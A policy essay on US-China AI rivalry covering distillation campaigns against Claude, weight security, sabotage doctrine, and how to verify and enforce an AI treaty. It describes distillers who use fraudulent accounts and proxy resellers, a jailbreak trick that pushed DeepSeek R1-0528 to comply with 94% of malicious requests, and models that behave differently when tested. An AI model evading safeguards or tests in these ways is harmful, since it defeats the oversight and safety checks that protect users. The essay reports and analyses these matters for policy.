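A developer distils a rival's model by sending it many questions and training its own model on the answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. OpenAI told a House committee the same month that DeepSeek's employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions, according to Just Security, an online journal on law and security.

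A larger campaign followed. SCSP reports that Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June to operators linked to Alibaba, who used almost 25,000 accounts. That is an average of 640,000 exchanges a day, but only about 26 a day per account, no more than a busy programmer might make. A company that looks at one account at a time could easily miss the campaign.

Three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, responded on 8 September with the advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They named Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu), and called distillation the core of these companies' strategy. They said that Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, and that Chinese companies send requests through "transfer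 stations", resellers that disguise where the requests come from. China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless, described distillation as a neutral, common technique, and threatened countermeasures, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state-run Global Times.

The advisory is careless in at least one passage, which places DeepSeek's use of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September. This is a reason not to rely on the advisory's details, though it doesn't refute the main accusation, which several companies made separately.

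How much distillation helps is unclear. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures don't measure its role in Chinese AI as a whole, and SCSP cautions that benchmark scores can't separate its effect from genuine engineering. The number of exchanges is a bad guide to the benefit. Anthropic attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and only 150,000 to DeepSeek, yet Moonshot and DeepSeek have had more impressive models than MiniMax.

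Distillation also can't replace pretraining. If Alibaba's exchanges produced 2,000 tokens each, they would total about 58 billion tokens, less than 0.2% of the 36 trillion that Alibaba probably used to train its July 2025 version of Qwen3. Distilled answers are more valuable in post-training, where a developer needs good examples of difficult work and may have few of its own. Because a distiller still needs plenty of chips for pretraining, chip controls and defences against distillation reinforce each other.

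The three agencies recommend that American companies watch for suspicious patterns of use, share what they learn, and subtly worsen their answers to suspected distillers. The last measure could harm honest customers, because those flagged by mistake would get worse answers without knowing it.

Anthropic has gone further. Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (2026) describes a feature that stops users from altering the record of a conversation, which makes it harder to extract Claude's reasoning. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that its new methods have cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%. A cut of that size would leave between 288,000 and 2.9 million exchanges in the Alibaba campaign. Even the lower figure is nearly twice the number of exchanges Anthropic attributed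 to DeepSeek. The company also can't count campaigns it fails to detect, and distillers can switch to another company's models.

The government has done less. Zhou notes that by mid-October it had not put any of the accused companies on its trade blacklist, the Entity List, for distillation. Blacklisting one or two might achieve little, because a wider group of Chinese developers is increasingly matching DeepSeek's advances, according to China Daily.

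tilmanr and Schaeffer think distillation deserves particular attention because it probably matters a lot and is relatively easy to fix. The new defences will test the first half of that claim. If they work as well as Anthropic reports and other companies adopt them, Chinese models released in 2027 should fall further behind. Ahmed already names the crackdown on distillation, along with export controls, as a reason why the lag could reach nine months. If Chinese developers keep up anyway, distillation mattered less than the three agencies believe.

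### Protecting model weights

Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" as long as China can steal model weights or copy research secrets. He cites a 2024 RAND study's judgement that American companies were not on course to protect themselves against a state and would probably need the government's help.

Companies can slow the theft of model weights by limiting how fast data can leave the machines that store them. Copying a model the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro, about 2.8 terabytes, would take about six hours at one gigabit a second but 26 days at ten megabits a second, which gives the security team much more time to notice. These limits do little to protect training techniques, which an employee can describe in a few pages or take to a new job.

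Strict security is expensive and annoys researchers, who have to work on locked-down machines and ask permission to see one another's code. But it requires nothing from China, threatens nobody, and prolongs a lead gained by other means. It should come before other measures, and the companies' poor public record on security is one of the better arguments for making it a legal duty.

### Restricting Chinese models at home

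Washington has so far avoided a general ban on Chinese open-weight models. Zhou describes a mixture of technical defences, procurement bans and support for American open models. On 20 November the Republican chairs of two House committees went further and recommended barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) reports that the chairs named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as users, and warned that removing the models later would take years.

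Some of these models have weaker safeguards. Anthropic cites CAISI's finding that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. A hospital or power company has good reason to be careful with such a model. But American developers would gain customers from a ban, so lawmakers should be somewhat suspicious of their support for one.

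A procurement ban is also hard to enforce, because a contractor can adapt a Chinese model, rename it and build it into a product. The government could require suppliers to disclose which model they started from, but it would have to check their answers. Above all, the ban protects American users but does very little to slow Chinese development, because a company that gives its model away earns nothing directly from most of its users.

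### Threatening sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed a much harsher kind of pressure in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. The three argue that if one state tried to dominate others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded, and that knowing this would deter any state from trying. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

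The sabotage would escalate in steps. A state would start by spying on the project, then use insiders or hackers to corrupt its training runs. If that failed, it could attack the data centre's power or cooling, and as a last resort bomb the building. The threat deters a rival only if the rival believes the other side would notice the project in time and be able and willing to damage it.

The hardest part may be noticing a rival's bid for dominance. A satellite can find a large data centre but can't show whether its owner is training a commercial model or making such a bid. Suppose one large project in 20 is a real bid, and an intelligence agency flags 90% of the real ones and 10% of the harmless ones. A state that attacked every flagged project would hit about two harmless ones for each real one. Supporters can reply that frontier projects employ thousands of people and are hard to hide from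 a determined spy service. That is true today, but projects will become easier to hide as the computing power needed for a given capability falls.

Critics also object that the red line is unclear, because AI improves in small steps and a state might not know when its rival had gone too far. Governments could name a specific limit, such as AI research that runs without human direction, and a graduated set of responses lets them start with something milder than an attack. But an outsider would struggle to tell whether a company had crossed that limit, since even METR, working inside Anthropic, could only estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

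The most serious objection is that sabotage could start a war. The Cairo Review warns that uncertainty about who is close to a breakthrough could prompt cyber or military attacks on data centres, and that China might move against Taiwan, where TSMC makes AI chips. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose that governments reduce the danger by agreeing on the steps of escalation in advance, building data centres far from cities, and letting rivals inspect projects. They also argue that governments will be tempted to sabotage rivals whether or not anyone makes it a doctrine. They are probably right, but publicly threatening sabotage could still make war more likely by committing leaders to act on doubtful intelligence.

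Sabotage may also achieve little. A developer could restart a ruined run from the last saved checkpoint and might lose only a few days, unless the attacker destroyed the checkpoints as well. Bauschard cites estimates that the United States has more than ten times as many data centres as China, so China would have more targets to sabotage than the United States would.

The doctrine would apply to the United States too. If Washington accepted it, Beijing would be entitled to sabotage an American project that was about to gain the commanding lead many American policymakers want.

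### Whether pressure helps or prevents an agreement

Anthropic argued in its May paper that tighter controls on chips and distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. It said this would make AI safer because a close race pressures companies to release models without proper testing and makes governments reluctant to regulate them. Anthropic also thinks China is most likely to engage on safety when the United States is well ahead.

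A lead of that size would make Amodei's hope of gaining a year or two much more realistic, because a country that slows down alone can gain only as much time as its lead gives it. But the country could just as easily use a two-year lead to get further ahead, and Anthropic would profit from weaker Chinese competition either way.

Critics think the pressure makes an agreement less likely. The Cairo Review argues that there can be no global safety rules without China, and that Chinese officials won't cooperate with a country that is trying to hold back their economy. It recommends easing controls on some chips, such as those for running finished models, to build trust. Bauschard adds that a large American lead could give Beijing a reason to act before the lead became permanent.

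Pressure has not ended all cooperation. In September 2026, with chip controls still in force and the distillation dispute at its height, the White House took steps towards an incident hotline with China, a move Amodei welcomed. But either side would give up very little by agreeing to a hotline, so this is weak evidence that China would accept limits on its developers.

The two sides may be arguing about different kinds of pressure. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will never accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. They propose that the United States threaten to throttle China's AI development in order to get a deal that limits both countries. This gives Beijing a reason to negotiate, because it can end the pressure by agreeing. If Washington plans to keep its controls no matter what China does, Beijing has no such reason,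 even if the controls slow Chinese developers just as much. Washington would therefore have to decide which controls it was willing to trade and persuade Beijing that it would lift them.

### When the weights are already public

None of these measures can recall an open-weight model after its release. Moonshot put Kimi K3 on sale on 16 July and posted its weights 11 days later, according to *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* from the Council on Foreign Relations. Once the weights were public, better defences against distillation could not remove what the model had learned from Claude. A procurement ban would not stop a criminal from using the model, and destroying Moonshot's data centres would not delete anyone else's copy. Chip controls could limit how many copies people run at once, but a few dozen H100s are enough to run one.

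Pressure can only affect the next release, by delaying it or persuading the developer to keep the weights private. Anthropic reports that Chinese companies already seem to be keeping more of their best models private, presumably for commercial reasons. American policy could work against this trend. The House chairs want to build up American open models as an alternative to Chinese ones, and a dangerous capability in an American open-weight model could not be recalled either.

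## An agreement with China and the response to a breach

Only the Chinese government can order a Chinese developer to stop a training run, so a limit that binds both countries needs its consent. The US and Chinese governments have begun to discuss AI risks, but nothing they have agreed to so far restricts what a developer in either country may build.

### What the two governments have agreed

The first formal talks on AI between the United States and China, in Geneva in May 2024, achieved little. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* explains that China treated them as part of a wider effort to stabilise relations, much like earlier talks on climate, while the Americans wanted a specialised channel for managing risks. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, China also sought relief from export controls. Later in 2024, the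 two countries agreed that people should keep control over nuclear weapons.

President Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, revived the talks in May 2026. After a summit in Washington in September, the two governments announced a regular AI dialogue and a channel for incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Negotiators also held AI talks alongside trade consultations that month, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). *Urgent* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, said the "next round" would be in November, so Beijing seems to count the negotiators' talks as the first round.

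It is unclear whether the November round took place. On 8 October a Foreign Ministry spokeswoman, Mao Ning, declined to give a date, Beijing Daily reported. On 11 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said a dialogue in Shenzhen would involve sharing testing methods and creating a direct alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but neither government appears to have announced a separate AI round, or results from one, by early December.

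The incident channel is also unfinished. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff it, which incidents would count or what either side should do after a warning. The article cites Christopher LaRoche, who fears that one country could mistake the other's technical accident for an attack.

According to the American account, the Shenzhen meeting produced an understanding on military AI. Bessent said that neither country should launch a major military operation without a human being involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That goes further than the 2024 agreement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But neither side has explained how the understanding will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military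 AI*, 2026). At the same talks, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

None of the public accounts of these agreements mentions verification. The military agreement would be especially hard to verify, because the same drone with the same software can fly with or without a person's approval, and a government could remove the approval step on the first day of a war.

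### How China controls its own developers

Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow rules enforced by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. If a service could influence public opinion, the company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. Officials can hold up a launch by delaying the registration, so China already has a form of approval before release. The rules don't cover models that a company uses only internally, and the MONITOR Act has the same gap.

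Beijing designed this system mainly to control political content. A report by Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, cited in a Jewish World Review column, finds that officials' concern has shifted from what AI systems can say to what they can do. Headlines in the consultancy's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, suggest the same shift. In September the regulator highlighted loss of control and AI's use in biology, and a standards committee issued the third version of a national safety framework. In October China introduced export controls on AI, though Concordia AI doesn't expect them to end the release of open-weight models.

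The Chinese government's legal power to stop a dangerous project is less clear. In late 2025 a senior legal scholar argued that the central government should have authority to pause systems that pose existential risks, according to an earlier issue of AI Safety in China. Chinese officials can probably stop a company without such a law, but a foreign government could more easily check a published power and a written order.

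Expertise is a bigger problem. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI Safety Dialog* lists eight ministries, agencies and security bodies with a stake in AI, plus a network of technical institutes, and finds that none is clearly empowered to evaluate frontier risks. If American officials reported a suspicious Chinese model, it is unclear who in Beijing could test it and give an authoritative answer.

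### What Chinese officials and scholars say about inspection

Chinese officials mostly speak about inspection indirectly. In September, Guo Jiakun, another Foreign Ministry spokesman, said the United Nations should play the central role in governing AI and China was willing to keep talking to the United States, according to Xinhua. In November, when asked about an American agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains, Mao objected to "closed and exclusive" circles, China News Service reported. Neither official said whether China would admit foreign inspectors.

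AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026) collected several Chinese scholars' views in May, with a warning that they are not official policy. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University thinks a sweeping agreement is unrealistic and prefers narrow work on testing, joint exercises and incident reports. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wants any exchange to be reciprocal and says China would not accept compliance rules "defined unilaterally by the US".

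Dong Ting, also of Tsinghua, goes furthest. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (2026), she argues that the two countries should start checking each other before they trust each other, because Cold War rivals did so in arms control. She wants the checks to be continuous, independent and jointly designed. So some influential Chinese scholars accept verification in principle but object to letting Americans write the tests.

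Export controls are a large part of the reason. Dong writes that terms such as "frontier threshold" have become tools of industrial policy that give the controls "a respectable name". The new American rule on renting chips abroad encourages that suspicion because it took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. A register of China's chips would help inspectors, but it would also show Washington where the controls were failing. Before handing over the register, Beijing will want to know how the United States would use it.

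The Carnegie Endowment argues that Washington should refuse to relax chip controls in return for Chinese safety commitments. That is good advice if the commitments are vague, because China could abandon a promise much more easily than the United States could recover the chips. It is less persuasive if China offers limits that inspectors can check and the chips go only to sites where inspectors are present. If Washington rules out relaxing the controls, American restraint is the main thing it has left to offer.

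### Three ways to check a claim

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 24 November 2026) brings together American, Chinese and British researchers. It examines how to turn a broad goal into a claim that someone can check, and groups the methods into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification.

Suppose one side claims that a data centre trained no model above 10^25 FLOP last month. The other side could check this through oversight, proofs or infrastructure. Oversight relies on people, such as inspectors who read the logs and question the engineers. A proof is evidence that the other side can test for itself, such as a computation that gives the same result when inspectors rerun it. Infrastructure includes equipment at the site, such as network taps and power meters.

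Oversight could start soonest but would expose the most secrets. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes an extreme version, in which the United States and China send human auditors to monitor everything in each other's frontier laboratories. Auditors with that much access could enforce detailed limits on research, but they could also take what they learned back to their own country. Proofs and infrastructure would reveal less. Dong correctly says that cryptography can already prove that something happened without revealing a model's weights, but it is still far too slow to cover all of a data centre's work.

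Shih and colleagues acknowledge that the methods vary in maturity. *Verification for International AI Governance* reaches fairly hopeful conclusions even under deliberately pessimistic assumptions. It finds that existing hardware would be enough to verify some agreements, while verifying others would require a large investment in new equipment.

### Nuclear safeguards

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, states without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Inspectors count it, put seals and cameras on it, and compare what they find with the records. The agency aims to notice if a "significant quantity" goes missing, which for highly enriched uranium means an amount containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. It tries to detect the loss of unirradiated weapon-grade material within about a month, because a state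 could turn the material into bomb parts in days or weeks.

Iraq showed the weakness of checking only what a state declares. Inspectors visited its nuclear centre at Tuwaitha about twice a year in the 1980s and found the declared material in order. After the Gulf War in 1991, inspectors with much wider powers discovered a large secret enrichment programme. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, in buildings that Iraq had not shown the earlier inspectors.

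In response, the agency approved the Additional Protocol in 1997. States that accept it must also declare research, uranium mines and the manufacture of equipment such as centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit undeclared places at 24 hours' notice and take swabs, which can reveal particles of enriched uranium long after the work has stopped. An AI agreement that let inspectors visit only declared data centres would repeat the mistake that the protocol was meant to correct.

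Detection also doesn't guarantee an effective response. In 1992 inspectors found that North Korea's account of its plutonium was inconsistent with their evidence. North Korea refused a special inspection the next year, announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006, 14 years after the inspectors' finding.

### Chemical and biological weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is a closer parallel to AI in one respect, because many of the chemicals it covers have commercial uses. Inspectors make routine visits to declared chemical plants, including plants in China and the United States. A member that suspects another of cheating can also demand a challenge inspection anywhere on the suspect's territory. The governing council can block the inspection only if three quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours.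 The host may cover equipment or lock up papers to protect its secrets, but it can't refuse entry.

No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever demanded a challenge inspection. Governments may fear revealing their intelligence, accusing someone wrongly or inviting a demand in return. The procedure is also slow for AI, since a host can keep inspectors out of the site for up to 108 hours after they enter the country, and a company could delete many files in that time.

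The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectors. A member can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action. The Soviet Union, which helped sponsor the convention, secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after signing and eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Western governments suspected the truth, but Russia admitted it only in 1992, after a defector described the programme to the British.

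Negotiators later spent years on an inspection system for the convention. The United States rejected their draft in 2001, arguing that it would endanger commercial and defence secrets without catching cheats. American AI companies would probably make the same argument against Chinese inspectors. Members still send each other voluntary reports, but these do not replace outside checks. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) makes the same point about self-reporting by AI developers.

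### Where the comparison with AI fails

Chips are AI's closest equivalent to enriched uranium, since they are scarce, countable and hard to make. But 25 kilograms of uranium-235 will be about as dangerous in ten years as it is today, while the number of chips needed for a given capability falls every year. A thief can also copy a model without removing the original, which is impossible with uranium. Inspectors can find traces of enrichment years later with a swab, but a training run may leave no physical trace once the owner has wiped the disks.

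The Non-Proliferation Treaty is also lopsided. It lets five countries, including the United States and China, keep nuclear weapons, and neither of those two has to accept the full inspections that other members do. An AI agreement would put inspectors into both countries' most valuable companies. Dong notes that a nuclear test is unmistakable, whereas an AI model can pass a dangerous threshold quietly or behave differently when it detects a test. She concludes that arms control offers only limited guidance. That seems right for testing models, but the old treaties are still the best guide available for counting chips, inspecting buildings and dealing with a refusal.

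### A draft treaty

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, have written a full draft of a much more ambitious agreement. It aims to prevent developers from building superintelligence until they can do so safely, while leaving today's AI applications in use. The United States and China would lead a coalition that other countries could join.

The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and cap further training of an existing model at 10^23. Owners would have to move any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into a declared, monitored facility. The threshold is this low so that a single unregistered cluster could not break the rule quickly, since sixteen H100s would need almost five years to perform 10^24 FLOP. A technical body would track the chips and verify how their owners used them, and members could demand challenge inspections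 of suspicious sites.

Its restrictions on research are more unusual. Members would outlaw work that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. A more efficient training method could do both, because a smaller hidden site could then do the same training. The restrictions directly address this problem, which weakens every other compute limit.

Countries that stayed out of the coalition would lose access to advanced chips. If any country, member or not, pursued a dangerous project, coalition members could take "protective actions", starting with sanctions and going as far as sabotage or military force as a last resort.

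Scher and colleagues concede that governments don't yet have the political will for such an agreement, and that advances in AI could make it less effective. The research ban seems to be the weakest part, because inspectors can't count algorithms as they can chips. A new algorithm may begin as a page of notes, and interviews and whistleblowers will catch only some of the people who write one. In the United States, a ban on publishing mathematics would also face a serious First Amendment challenge. But without the ban, the limits would have to keep falling until inspectors were looking for clusters no larger than those in a university laboratory.

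The threat of force might discourage a small country from hosting a secret project, but it is much less credible against a nuclear power. It could also start the kind of conflict that the agreement is meant to prevent. Supporters can reply that an agreement without penalties for outsiders would move the dangerous work abroad. Trade and chip restrictions would address most of that concern at far less risk.

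### Detection, response and breakout

Any agreement has to pass the same test, whether its limits are strict or loose:

detection time + response time < breakout time

Breakout time runs from the start of a breach until it yields the forbidden capability. Response time runs from the first good evidence of the breach until some action stops the project or cancels its advantage. A speech or an asset freeze counts as a response only if it does one of these.

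Suppose a forbidden capability takes 10^26 FLOP and a hidden site has 20,000 H100s. The main training run would take 143 days. Intelligence agencies review the evidence once a month and have a 25% chance of spotting the site each time. Once they spot it, the response takes 60 days: five for inspectors to get in, 15 for them to examine the records, 20 for governments to decide, and 20 for their measures to work.

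To leave enough time, the agencies have to find the site by day 83. They will have completed two reviews by then, so the chance of success is

1 − 0.75² ≈ 44%

If the governments had agreed in advance how to respond to a breach, and so cut the response time to ten days, there would be time for four reviews and the chance would rise substantially, to 68%. But if training efficiency improved sixfold in the next year, the run would take only 24 days and would end before the first monthly review.

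The inequality also gives the largest hidden site that an agreement can tolerate:

chips = compute required ÷ (3.5 × 10^19 × (detection time + response time))

With these monthly reviews, it takes eight months to reach a 90% chance of detecting a breach. Adding the 60-day response gives 300 days, so the agreement would be safe only if nobody could hide more than about 9,500 H100s, which is close to the smallest site that satellites can reliably find. A year later, that limit would fall to about 1,600. An agreement that is safe when leaders sign it can therefore become unsafe soon afterwards, unless they also slow the spread of better methods or find much better ways to search.

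If the United States and China both stopped where they are now, a Chinese project that cheated would first have to close a gap of several months, while an American one would start in the lead. China would therefore have less time to catch an American breach than the United States would have to catch a Chinese one. Chinese negotiators have good reason to demand inspections at least as intrusive as any that Americans want.

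A country could protect itself by keeping chips in reserve so that it could quickly match a cheating rival. With 100,000 H100s, it could repeat the forbidden run in 29 days. But the other country would have to worry that the reserve could be used to break out just as quickly. Inspectors could put seals on both countries' reserves, which would at least reveal at once if either side started using them.

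### A ladder of responses

Past responses to treaty violations have been far too slow for AI. American satellites spotted an illegal Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk in 1983, but Moscow did not admit the breach until 1989. In 2014, the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned missile, and it left the treaty in 2019. Members of the chemical weapons treaty suspended Syria's voting rights four years after attacks that investigators had attributed to its air force.

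An AI agreement would need to set deadlines in advance. One possible ladder is:

| Response | Proof needed | Who decides | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private consultation | An unexplained alarm, record or report | Either government | 2 days |
| Challenge inspection | A written reason for suspicion | Either government, unless a technical panel votes to stop it | 5 days |
| Suspension of the disputed work, with seals on the chips | Refused entry, missing records or a failed rerun | Automatic under the agreement | 1 day |
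| Suspension of benefits, such as chip licences | A panel finding that a breach is more likely than not | The injured government | 2 weeks |
| Sanctions on companies, officials or the state | A panel finding based on strong evidence, or continued refusal of entry | Each government, with its allies | 1 month |
| Withdrawal and a return to training | A serious breach that continues, or evidence that breakout is close | The head of government | Immediate in an emergency |

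The first three steps take eight days, so a prepared response could be much faster than the 60 days in the example. These steps also do the least damage if the suspicion is wrong. An innocent company would lose a few days' work on some of its chips, while a mistaken sanction could wreck the agreement.

The panel should judge the facts and leave the penalty to governments. A panel of three American and three Chinese experts would often deadlock, so it would need some members from countries that both sides trust. The UN Security Council could not fill this role, because the United States and China could each veto a finding against itself.

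The first suspicion of a breach will often come from intelligence, and the agency that collected it may not want to reveal how. In 2003 the United States told the Security Council that Iraq had secret weapons programmes, relying partly on an informant who had made up his story. An accusation from a spy service should therefore be enough to trigger an inspection, but not sanctions. If the accused country refuses to let inspectors in, everybody can see the refusal and treat it as evidence.

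The ladder should also distinguish a company's breach from a government's. If Moonshot broke the limit and Beijing stopped the run, reported it and let inspectors confirm that the chips were off, the agreement would have worked. Punishing China for this would encourage its officials to hide the next case. If Beijing protected the company, the other side should treat the breach as China's own.

The automatic step fails if a government is determined to cheat, because that government won't seal its own chips. The injured country can then impose sanctions, but these rarely stop a government within weeks. Its most dependable response is to resume its own training. It may also consider sabotage, which carries the risks of escalation described earlier. The threat to resume training is believable because the country would want to carry it out anyway, but it deters cheating only if the other government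 prefers mutual restraint to a race.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice of withdrawal, but a country with 100,000 declared H100s could finish the forbidden training run in one month. An AI agreement should therefore keep the inspectors and seals in place until the notice period ends. A government might expel the inspectors anyway, but its rivals would then know of the breach on the first day.

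### First agreements that could be checked now

Washington and Beijing are far from accepting such a system. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* quotes Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, who wants agreements that put some constraints on China's AI development and "modest constraints" on America's. Chinese scholars who insist on reciprocity are unlikely to welcome that imbalance. The sceptics in ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* doubt that Beijing would keep its word, given its record in arms control, and expect it to use talks to complain about export controls. Small agreements that either side can check would be a low-risk way to test those doubts.

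The incident channel is the natural place to start. The two governments could promise that when either learns an AI agent has broken into a system in the other country, it will report the break-in within 72 hours. The victim would often have its own evidence, so it could tell when a report was late or missing. Before the November talks, *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post by 玉渊谭天, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, called for specifying which incidents to report, how quickly, and what happens if a country fails to report one. American and Chinese experts have begun to clarify what each side means by "loss of control". They worked through cases at an unofficial meeting in Dubai in 2025, according to CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

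Another possible agreement is a waiting period for open weights. Developers in both countries could promise to wait 30 days between putting a powerful model on sale and publishing its weights, so that both governments could test it first. Moonshot waited 12 days with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Anyone could check compliance by comparing the two release dates. The promise would mostly bind Chinese companies, because the leading American models are closed, so Beijing would want something in return. Washington could offer Chinese government testers supervised access to new American models, with a limit on the number of questions to prevent distillation.

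The two countries could also exchange lists of their data centres above 100 megawatts. Each could use its own satellites to look for sites missing from the other's list, without site visits. The lists would not show what the chips were doing, but inspectors would need them if a stricter agreement followed.

Scientists from both countries could build and attack a verification system together. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) cites the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. Both governments learned that the instruments worked, and two years later they brought a stalled treaty limiting nuclear tests into force. In a modern version, scientists could put network taps on a few racks of ordinary chips in a neutral country and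 use the chips to run an open-weight model that contains no secrets. Each team would try to run forbidden work without the other noticing. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, also recommends using the dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

Asia Society expects the wider arrangements between the two governments to take at least one to two years. By then, better training methods would have weakened any compute limit set today. The scientists would therefore have to start their experiment well before diplomats agreed on its purpose.
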